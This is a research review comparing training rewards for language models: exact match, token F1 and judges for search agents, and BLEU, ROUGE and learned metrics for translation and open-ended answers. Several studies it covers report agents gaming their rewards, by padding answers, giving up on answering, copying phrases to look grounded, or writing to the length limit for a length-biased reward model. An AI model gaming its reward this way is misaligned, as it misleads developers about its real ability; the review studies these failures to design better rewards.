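Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, trained search agents with a language model standing in for the search engine, which saves the cost of real searches. In preliminary runs with exact match as the reward, the agents often wrote excessively long answers to increase the chance of including the correct one. This is puzzling because under exact match, as usually defined, a single extra word turns a reward of 1 into 0.

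The likely explanation is that the reward in those runs checked whether the reference appeared anywhere in the answer. Sun and colleagues don't define the reward's matching rule. They use strict exact match for their tests, but if they had also used it for the reward, padding would have lowered the agents' reward. Under a containment rule, adding words never lowers the reward, and a list of all *k* candidates gets a reward of 1. The keyword reward that counted matches without penalizing misses had the same flaw.

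The two rules can also give very different scores in evaluation. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, notes that one popular baseline reports a containment score under the name "cover-EM", which raises its numbers by 5 to 15 percentage points.

Sun and colleagues switched to token F1, which penalizes each unmatched word, and used it for every agent they trained by reinforcement learning. The long answers are therefore good evidence against rewarding containment, but they provide little evidence about strict exact match.

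### Token F1 and exact match on the same agent

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards directly. The researchers rebuilt Search-R1, an agent that searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia, and trained it with different rewards, keeping the rest of the setup the same. They used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 3 billion parameters and trained them with PPO, which compares each reward with a second network's prediction instead of with a group average. The table shows average scores on seven question-answering benchmarks.

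| Training reward | 7B, exact match | 7B, token F1 | 3B, exact match | 3B, token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token F1 | 0.391 | 0.471 | 0.288 | 0.350 |
| Exact match | 0.422 | 0.496 | 0.297 | 0.352 |
| Token F1 with penalties | 0.429 | 0.525 | 0.321 | 0.400 |

Training on token F1 alone gave the lowest scores, even on token F1 itself. The choice of reward mattered somewhat more than whether the prompt required the 7B agent to write out its reasoning. Removing that requirement raised exact match from 0.403 to 0.422.

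During the first 250 steps, while training was still stable, answers were on average about 18% longer under token F1 than under exact match, as the threshold predicts. If a model adds a word it is unsure of to a correct two-word answer and the word is wrong, the exact match score falls from 1 to 0, but token F1 falls only from 1.00 to 0.80.

Longer answers can't explain why the agent also did worse on token F1. The larger problem was that it answered a smaller share of questions when its score fell sharply, while its accuracy on the ones it did answer stayed fairly stable. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong one both earn zero, so the agent can avoid the work of answering without being penalized.

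This explanation is incomplete, because exact match also gives silence and wrong answers the same score. If anything, token F1 should make answering more attractive. Suppose an agent's answers match the reference exactly 30% of the time and otherwise have an average token F1 of 0.2. Answering then earns an average of 0.30 under exact match and 0.44 under token F1, while silence earns zero under both. The collapse must also depend on something in the training process other than the average reward.

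In another experiment by Xu and colleagues, an agent trained on exact match with the older prompt, which required written reasoning, also collapsed. Late in training it failed to make valid searches or replied that it couldn't answer, although it was capable of doing so. Agents can therefore learn to refuse to answer under exact match as well as token F1.

The remedy was to subtract 0.1 from the reward if the agent never searched and another 0.1 if it gave no answer:

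$$R = \text{F1} - 0.1 \cdot [\text{no search}] - 0.1 \cdot [\text{no answer}].$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. With these penalties, training stayed stable and the agent overtook the one trained on exact match. Its lead in exact match is only 0.007 for the larger model and 0.024 for the smaller one, and each score is a single figure without an error range. The agent trained on exact match had no penalties, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of partial credit from that of the penalties.

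The penalty for not answering encourages guessing. An agent that has searched and found nothing useful now loses 0.1 if it gives no answer, but loses nothing if it answers wrongly. The test scores can't show how much it guesses, because they also treat wrong and missing answers alike. For the 7B model, average token F1 exceeds average exact match by 0.096 when it is trained with the penalties, compared with 0.080 when it is trained on token F1 alone and 0.074 when it is trained on exact match. More of the penalized agent's token F1 score therefore comes from partial matches. This could reflect more guessing, but the partial matches may also be correct answers worded differently.

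### The opposite result in a smaller model

In September 2026, Jayadas and colleagues reported that exact match was the worst of three rewards for training Qwen3.5-0.8B with GRPO on a single set of multi-step questions. The other two rewards were token F1 and token F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any output in the right format. The team ran each reward with three random seeds and tested every saved version of the agent on 51,713 questions from seven benchmarks. The table compares the best versions from the first 180 steps, averaged over the seeds.

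| Training reward | Exact match | Token F1 | Answer contains the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.092 | 0.123 | 0.146 |
| Exact match | 0.271 | 0.340 | 0.300 |
| Token F1 | 0.305 | 0.393 | 0.370 |
| Token F1, minimum 0.1 | 0.307 | 0.389 | 0.353 |

Of the three rewards, exact match produced the fewest exact matches with all three seeds. If the rewards made no difference, a reward chosen in advance would have a 1/27 chance (about 4%) of coming last all three times.

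Jayadas and colleagues suspect that too many groups gave no signal. Early in training, just under 5% of the agent's answers were exact matches, and each group had five outputs. Even if every question were equally hard, nearly 80% of groups would contain no exact match and give the agent nothing to learn from. Questions surely vary in difficulty, which makes the share higher. Token F1 can still rank the outputs in many of these groups. But the researchers didn't record how much rewards varied within groups, so their explanation is untested. A larger group might help as much as a different reward. With 20 outputs per group and equally hard questions, the share without an exact match would fall to about 40%.

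When they finished, the agents trained on exact match were at least as accurate as the others. On the four benchmarks with multi-step questions, agents of every kind did best when they finished after two searches. In those cases, the agents trained on exact match got 38.6% right, compared with 37.8% for token F1 and 34.1% for token F1 with the minimum. But they failed to finish 22.8% of all the multi-step questions, compared with 12.7% and 5.0% for the other two. These comparisons are only descriptive, because each kind of agent finished a different set of questions.

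Agents that never finished had usually hit the 8,192-token limit. Under exact match, a wrong answer earns zero, the same as a run cut off by the limit, so the agent has little reason to stop searching until it can answer correctly. Token F1 often gives a wrong answer partial credit. In the longest runs, the agent trained on token F1 went from 6.6 searches per question to 3.4, while the one trained on exact match ended at 6.2. This difference is expected from the reward arithmetic, but the 7B agent's results contradicted that expectation. In both studies, though, the less successful agent lost points mainly by failing to answer.

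The last column of the table also shows how the rewards affected wording. The containment score exceeds exact match by 0.029 for the agent trained on exact match and by 0.065 for the one trained on token F1. The agent trained on token F1 more often added other words to the reference, which exact match counts as wrong. So part of the benefit of training on exact match is that the agent learns the expected form of the answer.

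Any well-formed answer, even a wild guess, receives at least the minimum reward of 0.1. With one seed, this minimum raised the share of questions that got a valid answer from 89.3% to 98.2%, but exact match rose by only 0.9 percentage points, so most of the additional answers were probably wrong. With another seed, the minimum produced the highest training reward of the three, 0.358, but the lowest peak exact-match rate in training, 20.5%.

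Model size alone doesn't explain why the two studies disagree. Jayadas and colleagues point out that R1-Searcher, an earlier system with 7 billion parameters, also did better with token F1 than with exact match, though that was a side experiment with a single seed. Their own agent didn't collapse under plain token F1, even though it wasn't penalized for not answering. They conclude that token F1 works better unless the agent stops answering, and that nobody yet knows what makes it stop.

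Their comparison may understate exact match because it stops a little over halfway through the training data, and sparse rewards may start slowly. With one seed, the agent trained on exact match improved from 0.249 to 0.318 by the end of a longer run and overtook the version with the minimum. The researchers also picked each agent's best version using the same questions they used to report its score, which inflates all the figures, possibly by different amounts.

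### A steady reward and falling accuracy

Verma describes a search agent whose training reward stood at about 0.50 while its exact match fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The agent was a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. This looks like a clear case of an agent exploiting token F1, but token F1 was only one of five parts of the reward:

$$R = \text{F1} + w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a I.$$

*G* measures how much of the answer's wording appears in the retrieved passages. *C* penalizes searches, *D* penalizes repeated queries and *I* penalizes invalid actions. Each *w* is a weight.

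The 26.8% comes from step 500 and the 19.9% from step 1,000. By then, about 88% of the agent's answers counted as grounded in the passages, and it made about one search per question. Searching once keeps the costs low, and copying a phrase from a retrieved page makes an answer look grounded, even if the page is the wrong one. But a question that links two facts usually needs two searches. At step 1,302 the run broke down, with outputs growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416.

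The 0.50 is the whole sum, so it doesn't show whether token F1 rose or fell. The size of the fall in exact match, from 26.8% to 19.9%, is also uncertain. Many early tests in this project used about 36 questions per benchmark, so the margin of error on one benchmark can reach 16 percentage points. Two later evaluations of a different version of the agent, each with 500 questions per benchmark, gave 30.8% and 23.1%. That gap is larger than the fall in exact match, and Verma hasn't resolved it.

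A separate run used token F1 alone and also collapsed. Xu and colleagues' agent had given up on answering, but this one searched again and again without getting more answers right, and Verma stopped the run at around step 600. Token F1 scores only the answer, so an extra search doesn't lower the reward unless the agent runs out of room. Yet the small agents in Jayadas and colleagues' study learned to search less under the same reward, perhaps because they often ran out of room.

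Verma's solution was to make the other four parts count only as far as the answer is right:

$$R = \text{F1} + \text{F1} \cdot \sigma(\text{F1}) \cdot (w_g G - w_c C - w_r D - w_a I), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

When token F1 is 0, the whole reward is 0, even if the answer looks well grounded. When token F1 is 1, the factor in front of the bracket is 0.73. The best version of the agent used this gate, and a run without it kept going but did worse.

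The gate uses token F1 to identify right answers, so it makes the same errors. A date with one wrong word out of three has a token F1 of 0.67, which makes the factor 0.44, so the wrong date still earns 60% of the bonus that a correct one would get for being grounded. The gate also removes the penalty for extra searches when the answer shares no word with the reference, so the agent can search any number of times on questions it can't answer.

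### Replacing token F1 with a judge

Wan and colleagues found in their audit that token F1 rewarded some wrong answers and scored some correct ones at zero. They also trained an agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with access to the live web, on each of two rewards. One version used token F1, and in the other Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite compared the answer with the reference and returned 1 or 0. The setup was otherwise the same. Each version had three runs of 320 steps, and the agent answered each training question eight times.

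In the training curves, the agent trained with the judge is well above the other. Wan and colleagues call the improvement substantial but give no figure. Their other results suggest a rough upper limit of 8.5 percentage points. The agent trained on token F1 answered 61.4% of the test questions correctly. Using the judge, changing the training algorithm and improving the training questions together raised this to 69.9%. Letting the agent recover from its own errors during the test raised it further, to 71.1%. Wan and colleagues report that the new algorithm and questions also helped, so the judge probably contributed less than the full 8.5 points.

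Like exact match, this judge gives no partial credit, so some groups still provide no signal. To make such groups rarer, Wan and colleagues had the agent try each question 256 times. They kept harder questions only if it succeeded in 2.5% to 10% of attempts, and easier ones only if it succeeded in 2.5% to 50%. But at a success rate of 2.5%, about 82% of groups of eight still contain no correct answer, so a model as weak as the one Jayadas and colleagues trained might have trouble learning from a judge too.

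Wan and colleagues also tried a small reward for ending with an answer that the judge rejects, much like the 0.1 minimum in the smaller study, but it made almost no difference. Their agent evidently didn't need this reward to give answers, even though without it a wrong answer and no answer both earned zero.

### Whether the test favors the judge

Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model from the same family as the training judge, graded the test. The two models almost always agree, so the agent trained with the judge was tested on almost the same standard it had trained on, while the other agent had trained on word overlap. If both models wrongly accept some kind of answer, the judge-trained agent could learn to produce it, and the test would count this as an improvement.

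This probably doesn't account for the whole gain. Training with GPT-5 Nano, a judge from a different company, worked about as well as training with Flash-Lite, even though Gemini still graded the test. If the agents had mainly learned their judges' quirks, the one trained with Flash-Lite should have had an advantage. The answers were also short and the judges could see the references, which left less room for persuasion than an essay would. Wan and colleagues also checked test verdicts by hand and largely agreed with them.

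None of this rules out a weakness that all three models share. Liu and colleagues' policy, for example, learned to write answers that judges from more than one company favored, though on open-ended tasks without references. Checking answers by hand is most informative for the agent trained with the judge, since only that agent could have learned what the judge wrongly accepts.

Even if every verdict were correct, the size of the gain would depend on the choice of test. An agent trained on token F1 learns to use the reference's form and length, and a judge gives it no credit for that. On an exact-match test, its closer match in form might offset some of its errors. But training on a measure doesn't guarantee a better score on it. Xu and colleagues' agent trained on plain token F1 came last on token F1, and Jayadas and colleagues' agents trained on exact match came last on exact match. Scoring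 both of Wan and colleagues' agents by exact match, and having people grade the answers on which they differ, would show how much of the gain depends on using Gemini as the grader.

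## Long answers and translation: one model, different rewards

The choice of grader matters even more for translations and long answers, because there are many ways to write a good one. Researchers who train the same model on different rewards often compare the results using one of those rewards or a closely related measure. The published comparisons disagree. In one, BLEU does nearly as well as a reward model, while in another, training on ROUGE-L makes the model worse.

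### Translation

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes an early attempt, an English-to-French translator that learned from 36 million sentence pairs, first by supervised training and then by reinforcement learning on a BLEU-like score for single sentences. The researchers compared a combination of eight models that had only supervised training with a combination of eight that also had reinforcement learning. Fluent speakers rated 500 translations from 0 to 6. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44.

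Google's researchers suggested that 500 sentences were too few, that the gain was too small for people to notice, or that BLEU doesn't match what people value. In their other results, the supervised neural system beat an older phrase-based one by 3.35 points of BLEU and 0.59 points of human rating, or about 0.18 rating points per point of BLEU. At that rate, reinforcement learning should have added 0.14 to the rating. The ratings showed no sign of such a gain, though the test may have been too small to rule it out. The researchers left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's production data.

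In *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021) compared BLEU with BLEURT as a reward. They started from supervised models that translated German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each sentence, they generated ten candidate translations and trained the model to prefer the highest-scoring candidate to the lowest-scoring. Training on smoothed BLEU improved BLEU only slightly. Training on BLEURT raised BLEURT scores by more than 10% in every language pair and lowered BLEU. In a human evaluation, however, the translations from BLEURT training tended to convey the source's meaning more fully.

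Shu and colleagues point out that smoothed BLEU often can't distinguish similar candidates, because two translations get the same score if they differ only in phrases that don't match the reference, while BLEURT can still rank them. The human evaluation is good evidence that a learned metric can be a better reward than BLEU, although Yan and colleagues later showed that BLEURT also rewards some text unrelated to the source.

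Feng and colleagues made a similar comparison with modern language models, using GRPO to train Qwen2.5 base models on 13,130 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The reward was BLEU, COMETKiwi or their sum. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference, while COMETKiwi is a learned metric that uses only the source and the translation. The table shows results for translation from English to Chinese. XCOMET, a learned metric that also uses the reference, wasn't used as a reward.

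| Model | Reward | BLEU | COMETKiwi | XCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 15.90 | 52.05 | 67.13 |
| | BLEU | 33.70 | 60.58 | 65.67 |
| | COMETKiwi | 24.32 | 69.75 | 76.92 |
| | Sum of both | 36.27 | 65.05 | 72.10 |
| 7B | None | 31.14 | 63.38 | 69.83 |
| | BLEU | 40.11 | 64.57 | 70.21 |
| | COMETKiwi | 23.07 | 72.07 | 79.37 |
| | Sum of both | 40.97 | 69.43 | 76.36 |

Training the smaller model on BLEU more than doubled its BLEU score. It also lowered XCOMET by 1.5 points and raised COMETKiwi by 8.5, so the two learned metrics give conflicting evidence about whether the translations improved. Training the larger model on COMETKiwi raised XCOMET by 9.5 points and lowered BLEU by 8.1.

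Training on the sum of the two rewards produced a higher BLEU score than training on BLEU alone, for both models and in both translation directions. A likely reason is that COMETKiwi distinguishes good translations from bad ones in groups where differences in BLEU are mostly noise. The policy would then get better at translating, which would raise BLEU too.

In Chinese-to-English translation, training with BLEU as the reward raised the smaller model's XCOMET score from 76.76 to 81.69 but lowered the larger model's from 84.99 to 82.12. The larger model started out translating better, so it had less to gain from imitating the references' wording. Supervised fine-tuning on parallel text gave the larger model a score of 84.80, also higher than its score after BLEU training.

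Feng and colleagues also tested the 7B models on three language pairs that weren't in the training data. The model trained on BLEU averaged 76.59 on XCOMET, below the 78.54 of Qwen's instruction-tuned model of the same size. The models trained on COMETKiwi and on the sum reached 82.43 and 81.96.

XCOMET isn't an independent measure here, because it belongs to the same family of metrics as COMETKiwi. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of interference when metrics are used to filter training data or choose among candidate translations. They found that tuning a system with one metric strongly distorted the scores that related metrics gave to individual translations, even though nobody had optimized those metrics directly. The same could happen in reinforcement learning. No human ratings back the XCOMET gains in Feng and colleagues' experiments,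 so the size of the real improvement is uncertain, although the human evaluation of the BLEURT-trained models makes some improvement plausible.

The problem is worse when the same measure is used as both the reward and the grader. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, from May 2026, compared rewards for Tibetan–Chinese translation and scored the results only by embedding similarity. The policy was Qwen3-4B, first trained on 5,000 sentence pairs. Most of the rewards included a check that the output didn't mix languages.

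| Reward | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|
| None, after initial fine-tuning | 0.559 |
| Embedding and language check | 0.716 |
| BLEU and language check | 0.638 |
| BLEU, embedding and language check | 0.618 |
| BLEU and embedding, no language check | 0.231 |

The embedding reward was bound to have an advantage on this test. In the ablation, BLEU, which the test doesn't favor, still produced half as much improvement as the embedding reward. Adding the embedding score to BLEU slightly lowered similarity, even though it should have helped. The researchers attribute this to BLEU restricting the policy's wording. However, Feng and colleagues found that a mixed reward worked well, and the Tibetan results are single figures with no error range.

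Without the language check, the policy often mixed Tibetan and Chinese. The researchers had added the check because a multilingual embedding model might reward such text. But the policy's embedding similarity ended far below where it started, so training seems to have broken down rather than taught the policy to exploit the embedding reward.

### BLEU and a reward model on general instructions

To test BLEU on open-ended questions, Chang and colleagues used 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. They had several language models write references and then counted how often the answer that people preferred also had the higher BLEU score.

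| Measure | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Always prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model, 8B | 76.7% |
| Reward model, 27B | 75.6% or 77.6% |

The paper gives the larger reward model's figure as 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its analysis, without explaining the difference. BLEU with five references is therefore either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. With 889 prompts, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so even the 3.4-point gap could be partly due to chance.

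References from a weak model made BLEU less accurate than simply choosing the longer answer. Overlong references also lowered BLEU's agreement with people, which fell across reference models as the difference in length between references and answers grew (a correlation of −0.78). Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Neither of BLEU's two parts, phrase matching and the brevity penalty, agreed well with people on its own.

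In a larger set of 18,219 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and programming. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, probably because equivalent expressions can look very different. These comparisons tested how BLEU ranks finished answers. Chang and colleagues later trained mostly on writing prompts, so they didn't test how much a policy would learn about mathematics from BLEU.

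They trained with GRPO on the 5,000 prompts, out of a pool of 50,000, where the untrained model's BLEU score was lowest. People wrote about 45% of the pool's references, and language models wrote the rest. The table gives average scores on four instruction-following benchmarks, all graded by GPT-4.1 mini. The Llama model had already had supervised training on the whole pool, because the original model couldn't handle chat prompts.

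| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| Supervised, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Supervised, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model, 8B | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

On the larger Qwen model, BLEU produced 89% of the improvement that the reward model did. Random rewards produced almost none, so the policy learned from BLEU's scores and not just from training. Nearly all of the gap between BLEU and the reward model comes from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions. On the other three benchmarks, the two trained models' scores are within 0.6 points. On the smaller Qwen model, BLEU produced 61% of the reward model's improvement.

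Two of the paper's co-authors compared answers from the BLEU and reward-model versions of Qwen2.5-7B to 120 prompts, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU answer better or tied in 67.5% of cases, and the other in 52.5%. The second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in the other 57 cases, so if more than six of this annotator's ratings were ties, they preferred the reward model's answer more often than BLEU's. The two annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.34 on the 63 pairs where both had a preference. The evaluation supports the claim that the models are close, but it can't show which is better.

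### What the references contribute

Changing the references can matter more in training than replacing BLEU with a reward model. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 1,000 hardest prompts with references from different sources. In the table, "Original" means the mixture of human and model answers that came with the dataset.

| Source of references | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 45.3 |
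| Five sources together | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

A stronger model doesn't necessarily write better references for training. References from Llama-3.1-8B worked nearly as well as Claude's, while those from Gemini, the highest-ranked of the models on Chatbot Arena, barely changed the policy's performance. Using five references raised BLEU's agreement with people but didn't produce a better policy than training with the single original reference. Across the five models that wrote references, BLEU's agreement with people correlated at only 0.34 with the trained policy's score, which could easily be chance with so few models.

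Length probably explains much of Gemini's result. Its references averaged about 670 tokens, but training cut off the policy's answers at 512. Against a 670-token reference, a 256-token answer gets a brevity penalty of 0.20 and a 512-token answer gets 0.73. Writing up to the limit can therefore raise the reward more than choosing better words. The original references were at most 512 tokens long, so the policy could match their length.

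Li and colleagues used weaker references. They trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models on about 29,500 prompts from three collections: questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", answers by an older OpenAI model, and document passages paired with instructions that would produce them. GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. Four of the paper's authors also rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names. The table shows the ratings for the 3-billion-parameter model.

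| Training | GPT-4's rating | People's rating | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.51 | 3.27 | 194 |
| Supervised | 2.57 | 2.07 | 146 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.29 | 3.20 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.40 | 3.18 | 180 |
| PrefBERT | 3.93 | 3.55 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.91 | 2.52 | 710 |

The ratings are plain averages over the three collections. Some of the paper's own overall figures don't fit the scores they summarize. For example, the paper gives PrefBERT an overall human rating of 3.36, although PrefBERT's rating on each collection is between 3.5 and 3.6.

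Training with ROUGE-L or BERTScore as the reward did not improve ratings from GPT-4 or from humans. With a smaller model of 1.5 billion parameters, ROUGE-L lowered GPT-4's rating from 3.10 to 2.56, and BERTScore lowered it to 2.42. Ratings fell most on the Reddit questions, where BERTScore lowered the smaller model's rating from 3.61 to 2.34. Li and colleagues describe the reference answers to these questions as casual and sometimes wrong. Supervised training on the same answers did similar damage. Much of the problem therefore lies in the references and would affect any method that trains a model to resemble them.

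Li and colleagues suggest that another reason is that the ROUGE-L signal was too weak, since the average reward rose by only 0.05 during training. This explanation is less convincing with GRPO, which rescales narrow ranges of reward. The reward differences within a group still need to reflect quality, and they may not when the reference is poor.

PrefBERT scored answers against the same references and still improved the policy, even on the Reddit questions. Unlike ROUGE-L, it can give a high score to an answer that covers the reference's content in better prose, because it was trained on quality ratings.

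### How much the model still has to learn

The untrained Qwen models had trouble following instructions, so training with BLEU had plenty of room to improve them. In one example from Chang and colleagues, someone asked for headlines about renewable energy and the model replied with a snippet of computer code and some Korean. An answer about energy would share far more words with any reasonable reference. When the answers in a group differ this much in quality, BLEU's errors rarely change which ones training favors.

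The results on easier prompts fit this explanation. Chang and colleagues also trained the model on sets of 1,000 prompts chosen by their initial BLEU score. Training on the hardest prompts, which had the lowest scores, gave a benchmark average of 45.3. Medium-difficulty prompts gave 38.8, and the easiest gave 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's 34.3. The policy's answers to the easy prompts were already similar to the reference, so it mostly learned from small differences in wording. Results with the reward model depended less on the choice of prompts, at least for the Qwen models.

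The same reasoning helps explain why the Llama model gained only 3.1 points from BLEU. Its earlier supervised training had already brought it closer to the references. It gained even less from the reward model, 2.5 points, which suggests that this starting model was hard to improve with either reward. Li and colleagues started from instruction-tuned models, which often already gave better answers than the Reddit references.

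Shi and colleagues tested rewards on models that had already learned to imitate good references. They first fine-tuned two models on DeepSeek-V3's answers to 60,000 prompts. Each model then wrote five new answers per prompt, and a reward picked the best and the worst, $y_w$ and $y_l$. The second stage trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

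Here *x* is the prompt, $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage, and σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the policy makes $y_w$ more likely relative to $y_l$. The reward only determines which answers become $y_w$ and $y_l$, so a tiny difference in score has the same effect as a large one, as it does in a GRPO group of two.

ROUGE in the table is the average of ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. The judge is the policy's own starting model, prompted to compare answers in pairs. Language models graded both benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

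| Reward in second stage | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| ROUGE | 56.4 | 52.1 | 50.9 | 67.4 |
| BERTScore | 58.8 | 53.0 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Judge without reference | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Judge with reference | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

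The judge with a reference added 18.6 points on average, compared with 7.6 for BERTScore and 6.4 for ROUGE. After the first stage, all five answers probably resembled DeepSeek's in style and structure. The answer that happened to share the most words with the reference wasn't necessarily the best, whereas the judge could check the answers for mistakes.

Both similarity measures still helped, unlike in Li and colleagues' experiments. DeepSeek-V3's answers were much better than the policy's own, so moving closer to them was usually an improvement. ROUGE raised scores by about 10 points on Arena-Hard but only about 2 on AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval scores are corrected for answer length and the Arena-Hard scores may not be, so ROUGE may partly have taught the models to write longer answers. The two benchmarks also use different prompts, which could explain some of the gap.

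When Shi and colleagues replaced DeepSeek's reference answers with weaker ones from GPT-4o-mini, Llama's final AlpacaEval score fell from 73.1 to 44.4. Most of that loss came from the supervised stage, in which Llama learned to imitate the references and reached only 28.7 instead of 53.9. Training with a judge guided by the references then added 15.7 points, not far below the 19.2 added with DeepSeek's. On Arena-Hard, the final score hardly changed, at 58.3 instead of 58.7.

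Rankings can also change with the length of training. With 1,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues' BLEU-trained model scored 45.3, ahead of the model trained with a reward model at 44.1. With 5,000 prompts, the BLEU-trained model fell behind, scoring 44.6 to the other's 45.9. It may have learned most of what it could from BLEU early on, while the other model kept improving, but differences this small between single runs may also be noise. The comparison with supervised training depends even more on training length. On the larger Qwen model, BLEU training beats a single supervised pass by 4.6 points but loses to longer supervised training by 1.2.

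The limit on answer length can also determine a ranking. Li and colleagues' reward model gave long answers higher scores. Their policy learned this within 60 steps and then wrote up to the limit of 1,024 tokens. Chang and colleagues used a different reward model and stopped answers at 512 tokens, which left less room for padding.

### Who does the grading

GPT-4 rated the padded answers as highly as those of the PrefBERT model, although it had been told to consider conciseness. The human raters put them below the untrained model's answers. If Li and colleagues had relied on GPT-4 alone, they would have reported a tie between PrefBERT and the reward model. The human raters weren't fully independent, because they had designed PrefBERT and could probably recognize some of the models by the length of their answers. Still, a gap of one point on a five-point scale is too large to attribute to their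 possible bias alone.

In this case, GPT-4 and the reward model shared a bias toward long answers. Shi and colleagues' results could contain a similar bias, because they used language models to grade policies trained with a language model judge, and no people rated the results. If the judges all favored a confident tone, for example, that would raise the scores of the judge-trained policies more than those of the policies trained on ROUGE or BERTScore. Length can't be the main reason for the judge-trained policies' lead, though, because the lead was larger on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, than on Arena-Hard.

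In the Tibetan study, changing the grader reversed one result. The researchers trained models to write Tibetan news headlines as well as to translate. On headlines, a fully supervised model had a higher ROUGE-L than the one trained on the embedding reward, 0.31 to 0.25, but GPT-5.2 preferred the embedding model's headline in 51.2% of comparisons and the supervised model's in 35.1%. In translation, the supervised model was better according to both GPT-5.2 and BLEU, an overlap score like ROUGE. A good headline can differ more from its reference than a good translation can, so an overlap score is more likely to be wrong about headlines.

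However, a grader that resembles a reward doesn't always favor the model trained with it. Pappone and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter model to explain medical entrance exam answers, using 1,000 steps of GRPO. They rewarded the explanations with embedding similarity, ROUGE-L or a language model judge, and tutors had written the references. Three other language models then compared the explanations in pairs, and the researchers converted the outcomes to Elo ratings, the system used in chess.

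| Reward for the explanation | Elo | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 1554 | 58.1% |
| Embedding and ROUGE-L | 1542 | – |
| ROUGE-L | 1507 | 58.0% |
| Judge | 1481 | 58.0% |

The policy trained with a judge came last, even though language models did the grading. Its rating was about the same as that of a supervised model without reinforcement learning (1485), and it varied more between runs and graders than the other policies' ratings. The differences are modest. The embedding reward's 47-point lead over ROUGE-L means winning about 57% of comparisons, and a 12-point lead means winning about 52%.

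The nearly identical accuracy is weak evidence about the three rewards, because every run also separately rewarded correct answers, the right format and written reasoning. Pappone and colleagues added all these rewards together without weights, so if their judge gave most explanations similar scores, the point for a correct answer would have outweighed the judge's score in many groups. This could help explain why a judge did worst here but best among the reference-based rewards in Shi and colleagues' study, where the reward for ranking answers was used alone.

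The table lists the main comparisons, with the rewards ordered by the score each produced. "Start" is the model before training on any of the listed rewards.

| Study and model | Grader | Result, best first |
|---|---|---|
| *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, English–French | People, 0–6 | Start 4.46, BLEU-like score 4.44 |
| Feng and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B, English–Chinese | XCOMET | COMETKiwi 76.9, sum 72.1, start 67.1, BLEU 65.7 |
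| *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Qwen3-4B | Embedding similarity | Embedding 0.72, BLEU 0.64, start 0.56 |
| Chang and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 mini | Reward model 45.9, BLEU 44.6, start 34.3 |
| Li and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B | GPT-4, 1–5 | PrefBERT 3.93, reward model 3.91, start 3.51, BERTScore 3.40, ROUGE-L 3.29 |
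| Li and colleagues, same models | People, 1–5 | PrefBERT 3.55, start 3.27, ROUGE-L 3.20, BERTScore 3.18, reward model 2.52 |
| Shi and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | GPT-4 on AlpacaEval | Reward model 73.9, judge with reference 73.1, judge without 67.5, BERTScore 58.8, ROUGE 56.4, start 53.9 |
| Pappone and colleagues, 8B model | Three language models, Elo | Embedding 1554, ROUGE-L 1507, judge 1481 |

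## When matching the reference makes text truer, and when it does not

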